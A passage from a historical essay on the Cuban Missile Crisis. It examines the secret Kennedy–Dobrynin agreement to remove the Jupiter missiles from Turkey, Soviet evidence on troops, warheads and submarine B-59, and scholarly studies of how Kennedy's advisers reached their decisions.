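| Jupiters | There could be no exchange, and NATO would have to decide, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis. | The President saw no insurmountable difficulty and was ready to agree, but needed four to five months. |
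| Secrecy | The memoir does not mention it. | A public announcement would tear NATO apart, and only two or three others in Washington knew. |

In both Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's accounts, Dobrynin brought up Turkey, and Robert Kennedy offered the Jupiters only in reply. This fitted the President's wish, stated on 20 October, to discuss the missiles only if the Russians asked. Dobrynin later denied hearing any threat of military action, but his own cable weakens that denial, since he reported the remark about bombing in it. In Khrushchev's memoir, Robert Kennedy fears that the army will overthrow his brother. The cable does not support this, since Dobrynin reported only that some generals, and others, were "itching for a fight".

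Dobrynin's cable is better evidence about the Jupiters than Robert Kennedy's memorandum to Rusk of 30 October. Dobrynin had no obvious reason to invent a period of four to five months for removing the missiles, or Robert Kennedy's explanation that NATO's procedures required it. Robert Kennedy wrote in the memorandum that he had told Dobrynin no deal was possible, but on the same day he was asking Dobrynin to help him keep the arrangement off paper, so he would have written this whether or not there was a deal.

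Accounts differ on how many people knew of the offer. Bundy named nine, Sorensen remembered six, and Rusk's memoir puts only five in the room. On 30 October Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that besides the President only Rusk and Thompson knew, apparently leaving himself out of the count. Even Bundy's list, the longest, leaves out Johnson, McCone, Dillon and Taylor, who all came back to the Cabinet Room at nine o'clock and went on debating what to do about Turkey. There Robert Kennedy, who had just made the offer to the Soviet ambassador, argued for waiting another day before saying anything to NATO about a trade. Most of those present could not have known about the offer.

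The President also prepared for a refusal. Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, to stand ready with a proposal that both sides withdraw their missiles from Turkey and Cuba. If Rusk sent word that the talks had failed, U Thant would announce the plan as his own, because Kennedy could accept the trade from the UN but not from Khrushchev. Khrushchev's announcement on Sunday made the plan unnecessary.

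Rusk kept the story to himself for about 25 years, and it depends largely on his memory. Making the arrangement did not commit Kennedy to using it. The arrangement fits everything Kennedy said on Saturday's tapes about not going to war over the Jupiters, but he also called up 24 air reserve squadrons that night to prepare for an invasion. Bernstein, writing before Rusk spoke, found nothing in the documents to show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had insisted on a public trade.

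### The returned letter and the November terms

Khrushchev accepted on Sunday 28 October. In public he mentioned only the US promise not to invade Cuba, but he also sent Kennedy a private letter that spelled out the agreement on Turkey.

On Tuesday Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported that the President confirmed the understanding but would not put it in writing, even confidentially. Robert Kennedy said that nobody could know where such a letter might surface, and that it could irreparably harm his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that his brother had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. When Dobrynin asked again whether the President really confirmed the understanding, Robert Kennedy said yes. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting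 for instructions, because he thought a refusal would weaken what Robert Kennedy had just said.

The public half of the settlement took longer to negotiate. Khrushchev had accepted UN inspection, but Fidel Castro would not let inspectors into Cuba. The two governments also disagreed about whether "offensive" weapons included the Il-28 bombers, which Kennedy had once been ready to accept but now wanted removed. The State Department's *November 1962* lists some of the papers the negotiations produced in a single week, including a five-page inventory of the weapons Washington considered offensive, a memorandum on the guarantee against invasion, and a report on a three-and-a-half-hour meeting with Soviet negotiators in New York.

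The Soviets eventually let the U.S. Navy inspect the missiles on the decks of the ships taking them home. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers within thirty days, and Kennedy lifted the blockade. Because inspectors never reached Cuba, Kennedy never turned his assurance against an invasion into a formal guarantee.

### Taking the Jupiters down

Kennedy still had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up missiles they valued, without telling them why. Robert Kennedy had promised to remove only the missiles in Turkey. But withdrawing those alone would have looked suspicious, so the thirty in Italy had to go too, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023). American officials described the change as "modernization", with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing the obsolete missiles.

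The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, agreed to the removal of the Jupiters when he met Kennedy in January 1963. The Turkish foreign minister agreed the same month but said his generals had the final word. The generals were harder to convince. They wanted Turkish sailors on the Polaris submarines, which the Americans refused. In March McNamara sent General Robert Wood to negotiate with them. Washington promised early delivery of some fighter-bombers and increased military aid instead of cutting it as planned. It also sent a Polaris submarine, the *Sam Houston*, to Izmir so the Turks could see one.

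Crews began dismantling the missiles in Italy at the start of April and in Turkey on 15 April. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, almost six months after Robert Kennedy had mentioned a period of four or five months. The Air Force named the operation Pot Pie. Its commanders did not know that they were carrying out an agreement with the Soviet Union, and neither did John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge. McNamara later recalled telling him not to ask why he had the job, because he would not get an answer.

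### Aims kept, dropped and added

Kennedy got the missiles out of Cuba, as he had intended since the first morning, and avoided a war over Berlin. He added the bombers to his demands after the main bargain was made, and he dropped the inspections in Cuba that his letter of 27 October had required. He also gave up invading Cuba, at least for the time being, though this was a smaller change than it sounds. Rusk thought the promise not to invade only restated what the United States had already agreed to in the UN Charter. On 27 October Martin told American embassies in Latin America that Washington could set the promise aside if Cuba behaved badly enough.

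It is harder to say whether Kennedy changed his mind about the Jupiters. He had already accepted on 20 October that he might have to give them up, so on Saturday the 27th he may just have been making a concession he had settled on a week before. But he had wanted to propose this only later, and he did so at the most threatening moment of the crisis. Because the missiles would not be removed for four to five months, he could promise at once and still tell himself, and later others, that they left after the threat was over.

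Rusk and Bundy had opposed the trade all day, but that evening Rusk proposed the assurance and Bundy supported it. Secrecy probably met their objection, though they may instead have decided that loyalty to Turkey mattered less than they had thought. Bundy had warned on the tape about what would happen if the Americans *appeared* to be trading, or *sounded* as if they wanted to, and a trade that nobody heard about would not have that effect. If he had been concerned about Turkey's right to a say in its own defence, a secret assurance would have been worse than a public one. In his memoir he admitted that some of their closest colleagues might have seen even the secret assurance as betraying an ally, and gave that as a reason for not telling them.

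The new option therefore satisfied the aim as Bundy had stated it, but it also gave the nine men a new aim, which was to keep the option secret from that evening on.

### Keeping the secret

Kennedy began concealing the trade within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on Sunday. He telephoned the three living former presidents and misled them all. Stern quotes him telling Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey, and assuring Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to their earlier proposal. Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev himself, asked whether there were any other conditions. Kennedy said there were none, except that the United States would not invade Cuba.

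The United States gave its allies the same account. Finletter had instructions for Sunday's NATO meeting not to hint at any readiness to meet the Soviet demand. The following March, the State Department was still warning its embassies in Ankara and Rome against a "fallacious comparison" between the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. It asked them not to help photographers, but also not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks, because interfering might look mysterious.

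The Kennedys gave the public the story of the Trollope ploy, which explained how Khrushchev could have asked for the removal of the Jupiters and then settled without it. Stern traces the story to an article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett in the *Saturday Evening Post*, written less than two weeks after the crisis with the help of leaks from the brothers. Bundy wrote that he and the others "denied in every forum that there was any deal", and that these denials were usually true in the narrowest sense.

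The secret came out gradually. *Thirteen Days* revealed in 1969 that Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had at least discussed the Jupiters. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that the Americans had made a deal with the Soviet Union, though how he knew is still unclear. Khrushchev's memoirs, published in 1974, stated outright that there had been a deal. In 1980 Bernstein, working from newly released American papers, could establish only a "hedged promise".

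Sorensen made the first clear American admission of the trade at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. After Dobrynin complained that Robert Kennedy's book had not properly described the deal, Sorensen confessed that the diaries behind it were "very explicit" about the Jupiters, and that as editor he had cut the passage because the agreement was still secret. Dobrynin's cable from the night of his meeting with Robert Kennedy appeared in English in 1994.

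## Soviet records: what Kennedy's advisers did not know

Dobrynin's cable was one of many Soviet papers that reached Western readers in the 1990s. American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis had begun to meet at conferences a few years earlier. At one of these, in Havana in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the Soviet deployment, shocked McNamara by saying that it had included short-range nuclear weapons. Historians also obtained military reports and officials' notes from meetings of the Presidium, the committee that led the Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) and so the country. The notes are fragmentary, often omitting the speaker's name and rarely including a time, but the officials who took them were not writing for the public.

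We can check some of the beliefs behind the American choices against these papers. The advisers were right, for instance, that they could hide their discovery of the missiles for a week. *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Garthoff, 1995) quotes Gromyko's report to Moscow after he saw Kennedy and Rusk on 18 October, in which he called an American attack on Cuba "almost inconceivable".

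### Troops and warheads

The advisers badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. Garthoff published the official American estimates in 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis* repeats them. Intelligence analysts estimated 4,500 troops on 3 October and 8,000 to 10,000 by 22 October. When they reviewed the evidence in early 1963, they still reached only 22,000. Castro later said there had been 40,000, and Sergo Mikoyan, whose father Anastas was Khrushchev's deputy, said 42,000. The National Security Archive (2013), which published translated Soviet military documents, gives almost 43,000. The Soviets had kept the men below deck during daylight on the voyage to Cuba.

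| Subject | American belief in October 1962 | Soviet evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | 8,000 to 10,000 | Almost 43,000 | Firm to within a few thousand |
| Medium-range launchers ready on 27 October | 24 | 24 | Firm; both sides' reports agree |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Assumed present, never found | 36, in Cuba from 4 October | Firm on the number |
| Warheads for the intermediate-range missiles | Assumed present, never found | 24, never unloaded from their ship | Firm on the number, less so on the arrival date |
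| Short-range nuclear warheads | Discounted | 98 | Fairly firm; another count gives 104 |
| Nuclear torpedoes | None known | 4, one on each submarine | Firm |

Much of the detail about the warheads comes from General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of them in Cuba. He wrote in the 1990s, probably from his own earlier papers, and his figures for the short-range weapons match the 1962 deployment orders. Morgan counts six more warheads, for a coastal defence missile called the Sopka.

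Morgan and the Archive both say the second warhead ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, arrived on 25 October. But Morgan also says it arrived just before the blockade, which began on the 24th. Arrival before the blockade seems more likely, because the Soviet leaders ordered the ship to the nearest port at their meeting of 22 and 23 October, according to the CPSU Presidium's *Protocol No. 60* (1962). Either way, the blockade kept out the intermediate-range missiles but not their warheads.

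American photo analysts were much more accurate about the missiles. In a report printed in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (2022), they concluded from pictures taken on 27 October that all 24 medium-range launchers were fully operational. Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, wrote in December that he could have fired from all 24 on 27 October.

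### The weapons meant for an invasion

Of the 98 short-range warheads, 80 were for the FKR, a cruise missile with a range of about 180 kilometres, 12 were for the Luna, a battlefield rocket, and six were bombs for the Il-28s. American analysts saw Lunas in photographs from 25 October and knew that they could carry nuclear warheads, but discounted the possibility that any such warheads were on the island. They mistook the FKR for the Sopka, which they thought carried only conventional explosives. According to the Archive, an FKR would probably have destroyed Guantánamo if the Americans had invaded.

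It is less clear who could have ordered such a launch. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let commanders in Cuba use the short-range weapons if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, though Gribkov said Malinovsky gave the same permission orally. On 22 October the Presidium discussed using these weapons against a landing. Malinovsky advised waiting, then telegraphed the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to prepare to repel an invasion without using any of the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Moscow strictly forbade using the warheads without its orders.

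The Archive concludes that Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. This seems too confident, since Moscow's known orders during the crisis forbade it. But the crews were physically able to fire the weapons, and on 27 October officers in Cuba disobeyed another of Moscow's orders, Khrushchev's ban on shooting at U-2s. Morgan explains that an anti-aircraft crew feared the pilot's photographs would guide an invasion, and that Pliyev's deputy approved the shot while Pliyev was out. Kennedy and his advisers took the shot for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

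The Joint Chiefs did not share McNamara's fear of an unauthorised launch. They were probably right about the missiles under discussion, because as far as the Archive can tell, the crews needed codes from Moscow. But the fear was reasonable for the short-range weapons, which neither McNamara nor the Chiefs knew were in Cuba.

### Submarine B-59

Kennedy had not wanted his first clash with the Soviets to be with a submarine, though he did not know how dangerous that might be. Four Soviet diesel submarines were sailing for Cuba, and each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of the explosive charges they would use to signal submarines, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the captains.

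On 27 October American ships and aircraft hunted the submarine B-59 until its batteries ran down and it had to surface. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later recalled temperatures of 50 degrees Celsius and sailors fainting (Arkhipov 1997, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). When the submarine surfaced among the American warships, aircraft flew just above it, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired cannon past them.

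The captain, Valentin Savitsky, may then have come close to using the nuclear torpedo, but the accounts conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), by the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, gives the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team. In Orlov's account, Savitsky rages that he will sink the Americans, then talks to Arkhipov and another officer and decides to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who captained one of the other submarines, said the episode happened after the submarine surfaced. He told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, Arkhipov realised that the Americans were only signalling, and the order never reached the torpedo crew.

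Ketov was not on B-59, and neither he nor Orlov saw what happened on the bridge. The Archive thinks Arkhipov's talk implicitly confirms the story. Arkhipov did confirm the confusion and said that the captain might have dived and assumed he was under attack, but he never mentioned an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo or took credit for stopping one. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, and the Russian government has not opened the main files. American ships' logs confirm that B-59 surfaced that evening. Savitsky's order is plausible, but it rests on recollections that former submariners made public more than thirty years later.

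### When Khrushchev decided to withdraw

Khrushchev told the Presidium on 22 October that he did not want a war and had meant only to "intimidate and restrain" the United States over Cuba. He had hoped to finish the deployment before anyone found out. At the same meeting the leaders called back the ships that had not yet reached Cuba, but ordered the four submarines to continue.

Three days later, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the Soviets might have to dismantle the missiles. According to the fuller notes of that meeting, the CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), he said this was not capitulation, "Because if we fire, they will also fire," and he wanted a firm American promise not to attack Cuba in return. Everyone agreed. A second set of notes, the CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), adds that he would let the United Nations inspect the work. Neither set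 mentions Turkey.

Khrushchev had not yet set a date, and he was still considering removing only the medium-range missiles. But he had accepted the main public terms of the settlement in principle a day before his first letter and two days before the secret assurance. In a paper from about the same day, which the U.S. State Department later published, American analysts predicted instead that Moscow would probably keep the missiles in place while it waited to see whether a trade was possible or the Americans would use more force.

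Khrushchev then increased his demands. On 27 October he told his colleagues that the Americans would probably not bring themselves to attack, though he could not be certain. If the Soviets also got the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan removed, he said, "then we will end up victorious." His colleagues supported him, according to the CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), so Bundy had been wrong to guess that they had overruled him. The letter Moscow broadcast left out Pakistan. Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans in November that the leaders had not thought of the Turkish bases until they read Lippmann's column. The Cubans hated the idea of a trade, so Mikoyan had a reason to blame the Americans for it, but the notes of 25 October fit his account.

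By Sunday Khrushchev was in a hurry. The CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records his first point as being that the Soviets have ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attack, and his second as "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." The notes list Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy only later, when the meeting resumed, so Khrushchev had probably decided to withdraw the missiles before the Presidium discussed the secret assurance. But the notes give no times, and he could have seen or heard of Dobrynin's cable before the note-taker listed it.

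Other news had alarmed Khrushchev since Saturday's meeting. His officers had shot down a U-2 against his orders. Castro had written from Havana that he expected an invasion within days, and urged Khrushchev to respond with a full nuclear strike if it came. Khrushchev later told his ambassador in Cuba that the warning from Havana helped force him to accept Kennedy's terms.

### Was the trade necessary?

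The main evidence that Kennedy did not need the trade is the notes of 25 October, which show that Khrushchev was ready to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba. Thompson guessed this on Saturday 27 October. In the 1980s McNamara and Bundy argued publicly that American conventional superiority in the Caribbean had settled the crisis. Khrushchev's public letter of 28 October also gives the promise not to invade as his reason for withdrawing the missiles, but this is weak evidence because he could not publicly mention a secret assurance.

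Other writers think the trade was decisive. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) stresses that Khrushchev announced the withdrawal only hours after Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) claims that Kennedy avoided nuclear war by secretly taking Stevenson's advice. The timing alone does not show that the trade was decisive, since much else had happened in those hours. A better argument is that by Saturday Khrushchev had publicly demanded the Jupiters, which made it harder to go back to the terms he would have accepted on Thursday. His attempt to get the agreement on Turkey in writing also suggests that he valued it.

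Both sides have to guess what Khrushchev would have done on Sunday if Robert Kennedy had refused to discuss Turkey. He would probably still have withdrawn the missiles, because he had agreed in principle to withdraw them on Thursday and was more frightened by Sunday. But he might have haggled for another day or two, while the Joint Chiefs were pressing for an air strike by Monday. The assurance about Turkey may therefore have affected how quickly the crisis ended more than whether Khrushchev withdrew.

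### Sound choices and good luck

The Soviet records are not evidence of how well the advisers reasoned, because the advisers could use only what they knew at the time. Their choices could have been sound given that information and still have turned out well by luck.

Kennedy's decision against an immediate air strike was sound, although some of the Soviet evidence makes the strike look better than it did in 1962. The Americans thought 48 medium-range missiles had reached Cuba, but Morgan gives 36. If Sweeney's bombers had destroyed about 27, as he hoped, about nine would have been left instead of 21. Taylor had argued that the Soviets would soon hide the missiles. But Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink*, which uses Soviet files declassified shortly before and after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, reports that Statsenko knew in July that they could not. Palm trees covered only a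 sixteenth of the planned missile sites.

The notes also give little support to Kennedy's fear for Berlin. Berlin was on the Presidium's agenda on 22 October, but the notes contain no plan to move against it, and those from the 28th contain no proposal to strike outside the Caribbean. However, no Russians had yet died in an American attack, and Khrushchev might have thought differently if thousands had been killed.

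Kennedy never heard the strongest argument against the strike. His military advisers expected an invasion to follow, and the invading troops would have met more than four times as many Soviet soldiers as American intelligence believed, supported by nuclear weapons. Kennedy had kept the strike ready as a next step, and he was lucky that Khrushchev gave in before Kennedy had to decide on it.

The blockade worked largely as its supporters had hoped. It gave Khrushchev time, and within three days he had called back his ships and accepted the idea of withdrawal. But it also led to the hunt for B-59, which carried a danger that nobody in Washington had considered. Bernstein lists other accidents during the crisis, including an American missile test in California that the Soviets might have taken for an attack. On 27 October another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters with nuclear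 weapons took off to help it. Bernstein complains that no one in the ExComm dwelled on the likelihood of catastrophic error. This is a little unfair to McNamara, who on the first day had worried about an unauthorised launch, but it is true of most of the ExComm's planning.

Radchenko and Zubok think that pure chance often determines whether the outcome is peace or catastrophe. In *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), James Lindsay credits luck and personal courage as much as diplomacy. Luck probably explains why none of the accidents on 27 October started a war, but not why Khrushchev had been willing to withdraw two days earlier.

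The trade was a sound choice even if Kennedy could have ended the crisis without it. He could not read the Presidium's notes, and he gave up fifteen obsolete missiles to reduce the risk of war. But the settlement removed fewer weapons than he thought. He had demanded the withdrawal of "offensive" weapons, and the Soviets at first planned to leave the 98 short-range warheads in Cuba and train Cubans to use the weapons that carried them. Mikoyan turned against this plan after weeks of arguing with Castro convinced him that Moscow could not control the Cuban leader. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons. The warheads left on 1 December, eleven days after Kennedy lifted the blockade.

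## Studies of how the group reached its choices

Scholars who ask how well Kennedy's advisers reasoned have to set aside what later emerged from the Soviet files and work from the American record. They disagree most about what happened to the group's aims. Some think the advisers discovered their aims as they talked. Others think Kennedy knew what he wanted from early on. Still others think he and his advisers settled on a course first, then described their aims in a way that made it seem right.

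The studies disagree partly because they used different sources. The political scientist Jack Snyder based *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) largely on books by Robert Kennedy, Sorensen, Schlesinger and Abel, which hid or played down the assurance about the Jupiters. Paul Anderson based *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1983) on detailed notes that participants took at four meetings, according to a *Book review* by Steyer and Laroche (2013). The book they review, *Talk at the Brink* (2012) by the sociologist David Gibson, draws on more than twenty hours of tape.

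### Aims that came out of objections

Anderson found that the ExComm took up one course of action at a time and said yes or no to it. In the usual model of a rational decision, people instead list their aims and alternatives, compare all the alternatives and pick the best. When members objected to a proposal, they named a result the group wanted to avoid, and the next proposal had to avoid it too. Their objections therefore led the group to aims that nobody had stated at the start.

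The blockade fits this account well. On Tuesday 16 October Kennedy wanted an air strike. His advisers objected that it would kill many Russians and that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor. By Thursday an acceptable plan had to leave Khrushchev a way to back down and could not involve the United States striking first. Kennedy had not had either condition in mind when he first looked at the photographs.

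Some objections revealed nothing about aims. When Taylor said that bombers could not destroy a hole in the ground, he was only correcting a belief about what bombing could do. The group also did not always consider options one at a time. On Friday Rusk had two teams write rival plans and criticise each other's work, and on Saturday Kennedy heard the plans side by side. But Anderson's yes-or-no pattern helps to explain why the blockade won. Supporters of a strike could accept the blockade without giving up the strike, because Kennedy kept the strike ready as a possible next step.

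The trade fits less well. Nitze and Bundy objected on 27 October that the allies would feel betrayed, and that evening Rusk found a form of the trade that met the objection. But the group had wanted to hold the alliance together since the first week, so the objection clarified that aim more than it revealed a new one. Bundy took the aim to mean that the allies should not see Washington trading away their defences.

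### Dangers the group stopped discussing

In *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions* (2012), Gibson makes the opposite assumption about aims, that the group had a clear goal of removing the missiles. He argues that the advisers had to construct their options, and that the connection between these options and the goal was often doubtful.

His method comes from conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns, interrupt and respond. He picked out the talk about three decisions, five of the twenty hours of tape, and transcribed it again in much finer detail. He treats the discussions as storytelling about the future. No speaker can settle an argument about the future by claiming to know it, so a story persuades people only if each step seems to follow from the one before. Speakers are also expected to respond to what someone has just said, so a danger that nobody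 takes up at once may drop out of the conversation.

Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, asks why the group accepted the blockade when every option looked bad. The worst danger was that the blockade would fail and the United States would then have to attack missiles that had become ready to fire. Gibson argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because this danger faded from the discussion. Speakers left it out, stopped themselves before reaching it or described it vaguely, and when someone did raise it, others interrupted or failed to respond. The group went through the same options repeatedly, each time almost as if it had never discussed them, until it could tell a story about the blockade that did not end in nuclear war. Gibson thinks that by then the advisers were partly working on "the problem of seeming to find a solution".

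The written records count against the strongest version of this argument. Kennedy made his choice on Saturday 20 October, in a meeting he did not tape, and the minutes show him, Rusk and Taylor discussing the danger openly.

A weaker version of Gibson's account still holds: the advisers mentioned the danger of striking after a blockade but did not think it through. Many of them were counting on being able to launch such a strike, but the minutes do not show anyone working out what it would be like once the crews could fire back. However, minutes leave out the hesitations and interruptions that Gibson relies on, so nobody can properly test his account for the most important day.

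Gibson's assumption of a clear goal is also doubtful. On Tuesday McNamara was willing to leave the missiles in Cuba if nobody could use them, and the first blockade papers did not list removal as an objective. The unclear goal caused problems in Gibson's own second case. Once the blockade began, the advisers could not agree which ships to stop because they could not explain how stopping a particular ship would get the missiles out. According to Steyer and Laroche's summary of Gibson, the advisers mostly looked for ways to justify letting ships through and hardly considered what would happen if one of those ships was carrying missiles.

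Gibson concludes that the tanker *Bucharest* reached Cuba mainly because Kennedy could not put off a decision any longer, and less because he was cautious. The day of argument while warships followed the tanker does look like indecision, whatever reason Kennedy gave for letting it through. But his deliberate choice of the *Marucla* for the first boarding suggests that by Friday 26 October he had a clear idea of what he wanted to signal to Khrushchev with the blockade.

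### Kennedy against his advisers

Stern and Gibson both studied the tapes of 27 October. They agree that Kennedy wanted to take up Khrushchev's public offer while most of his advisers wanted to answer the private letter, but they disagree about who prevailed.

In his article for History News Network, Stern argues that Kennedy led a group that resisted him almost unanimously. When Rusk proposed wording that set Turkey aside as a separate matter, Kennedy asked whether this wasn't rejecting the morning's offer. Bundy and Rusk said it was not. Dillon admitted that it rejected the immediate connection between Turkey and Cuba, which he said they had to do. Kennedy insisted that they were not rejecting it. He said he was thinking about having to fly 500 sorties and perhaps invade, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey." Stern thinks the opposition made Kennedy more determined.

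In Gibson's reading, the advisers tried to keep the President from a decision he was about to make. They rarely confronted him. They kept saying that Khrushchev would return to his first terms, Kennedy kept saying that he would not, and nobody reconciled the two accounts. Sometimes the advisers treated disagreement as agreement. They eventually got the letter they wanted.

Each of them is right about part of the evening. Kennedy gave way on the letter in the Cabinet Room, but soon afterwards a smaller group in the Oval Office agreed to his assurance about the Jupiters. Stern has the better case on the outcome, because that assurance went to Moscow along with the letter.

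But Kennedy could have ended the argument that afternoon and chose not to. Bundy told him that if he was sure the trade was the best way out, he should immediately send Khrushchev a personal telegram accepting it. Kennedy refused because he did not want to force the trade on Turkey and NATO. He wanted them to feel that it was the wiser course, and said that until then he would prefer "the total blockade route" to an attack. Stern portrays Kennedy as having a settled purpose and timid colleagues, but the tape shows that he shared some of their concern for the alliance and had not yet found a way to trade the missiles without harming it.

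Stern's reading that Kennedy led his advisers does not fit the choice of a blockade. Kennedy was at first the most persistent defender of a limited strike, while McNamara and Thompson developed the blockade as an alternative. Several advisers supported the blockade before he did. By Friday 19 October he was defending it to the Joint Chiefs, warning them that an attack on Cuba could lead to 80 to 100 million casualties.

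### How the advisers described the problem

In *Ontologies, Problem Representation, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sylvan and Thorson (1992) argue that the way people describe a problem disposes them towards some options before they compare any, so they think a study of how people choose among options may start too late. They look first at problem representation, meaning how a person describes the situation to be dealt with, and at the "ontology" behind the description, the kinds of things the person takes the situation to contain. They are less interested in whether a description was accurate than in how people built and changed it. Their example is a model of the debate over whether the missiles in Cuba were offensive.

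Working from the same photographs and mostly the same estimates, McNamara described the problem as Kennedy's public promise to act and arrived at a blockade, while Taylor described it as weapons that could hit the United States and kept adding targets. McNamara's account of his reasoning on the first evening gives the order of his thoughts and suggests that he settled on his description of the problem before he favored a blockade.

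The word "offensive" later affected Kennedy's aims directly. In September it had let him accept the anti-aircraft missiles. In his speech of 22 October he applied it to the Il-28 bombers, which he had been willing to tolerate, and by November he was demanding their removal. Politics and bargaining no doubt played a part, but he would have found it awkward to let the bombers stay after publicly calling them offensive.

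Support for the trade also depended on how people described the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy saw them as obsolete weapons much like the ones in Cuba, so an exchange looked fair to him, while Nitze and Bundy saw them as part of a promise to an ally, so it looked like a betrayal to them. The two sides could disagree without any new facts about the missiles. Sylvan and Thorson's approach does less to explain why Ball and McCone changed their minds that afternoon. They still didn't see the Jupiters as part of a fair exchange, but had worked out that the United States would probably lose them anyway if it attacked Cuba.

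Zeev Maoz argues in *Framing the National Interest* (1990), using the missile crisis as one example, that a group can also change its choice without any member changing preferences. Members may switch because someone has manipulated how the group decides, for instance by controlling the order in which it considers the options or how it words them.

On 20 October some advisers wanted an ultimatum, some a freeze and some a negotiation. All of them could support a blockade because Kennedy left open what would follow, so the majority does not show that they had come to share an aim. On 27 October Kennedy settled the assurance about the missiles in Turkey with a smaller group that left out Taylor, McCone and Dillon. But manipulation of this kind does not explain why Bundy kept changing his position in the first week, when he supported a limited strike on Tuesday, no action on Thursday and a strike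 again on Friday. Gibson found such changes common, and thinks the usual division of the group into hawks and doves makes its members seem much more consistent than they were.

### A conflict Kennedy may have hidden from himself

Snyder begins with the idea that leaders in a crisis want both to avoid war and to keep their prestige and the credibility of their promises. These aims conflict, because standing firm risks war and giving way loses credibility. Snyder takes from cognitive psychology the idea that when a situation is unclear, people tend to suppress an uncomfortable conflict like this one by describing the choice so that a single policy seems to serve both aims.

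According to Snyder, Kennedy persuaded himself that a compromise would reduce the risk of war briefly but increase it later. If so, refusing to compromise would protect both peace and American prestige, and he did not have to choose between them. Bernstein quotes a remark from the tapes that fits Snyder's account. On the first day, after regretting his September warnings, Kennedy said that if the Soviets went ahead and he did nothing, "then I think our risks increase".

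But Kennedy's belief could be convenient and still reasonable. Khrushchev had been threatening West Berlin for years, so Kennedy had some reason to expect more pressure there if he backed down in Cuba. To show that Kennedy was hiding a conflict from himself, Snyder would need to find him ignoring the costs of standing firm. But Kennedy keeps returning to those costs on the tapes, and he seems to have been well aware that his aims conflicted. He told the Joint Chiefs, for example, that an attack and a blockade could each bring trouble in Berlin.

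Snyder's theory explains the trade less well. He describes Kennedy's policy as one of no compromise, and counts the promise not to invade Cuba as the only concession, and a small one. But on 27 October Kennedy argued for hours that a compromise was better than a war, and tried to get his advisers to face the conflict between prestige and peace. He then kept most of his prestige by hiding the concession from the public, which did not require him to deceive himself.

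The theory fits some of Kennedy's advisers better. Bundy and Thompson argued on Saturday that the United States should not offer the Jupiters and that Khrushchev might well settle without them. If both were true, the United States would lose nothing by standing firm. This is the kind of comfortable belief Snyder describes, but Thompson's guess matches the notes of what Khrushchev had told his colleagues two days before.

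### Elections, impeachment and the chance of an invasion

Kennedy may also have aimed to survive politically, though nobody wanted to list that as an aim. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) makes the most developed recent case for this. Glaeser, a sociologist, argues that an American president always makes foreign policy while also campaigning. Republicans and Democrats had competed to sound more anti-communist since the late 1940s. In 1960 Kennedy blamed the Republicans for having "lost Cuba" and for letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles, even after the Defense Department had told him that the Soviets were not ahead.

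In 1962 Republicans were using the same tactic against Kennedy. Senator Kenneth Keating of New York had been saying since September that the Soviets were building offensive bases in Cuba, and the administration had denied it. Republicans made Cuba a major issue in the congressional elections and persuaded Congress to authorise force in advance. They dropped the issue only after Kennedy announced the blockade.

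Glaeser's most vivid evidence is a conversation between the Kennedy brothers on the eve of the blockade. The President said he had had no choice. Robert Kennedy agreed and told him he would have been impeached if he had done less. "I would have been impeached," the President replied. Glaeser takes this as a sign of how much the President was thinking about voters. John Steinbruner, whose theory of decision-making Snyder uses, had earlier examined the psychology behind Kennedy's certainty about impeachment.

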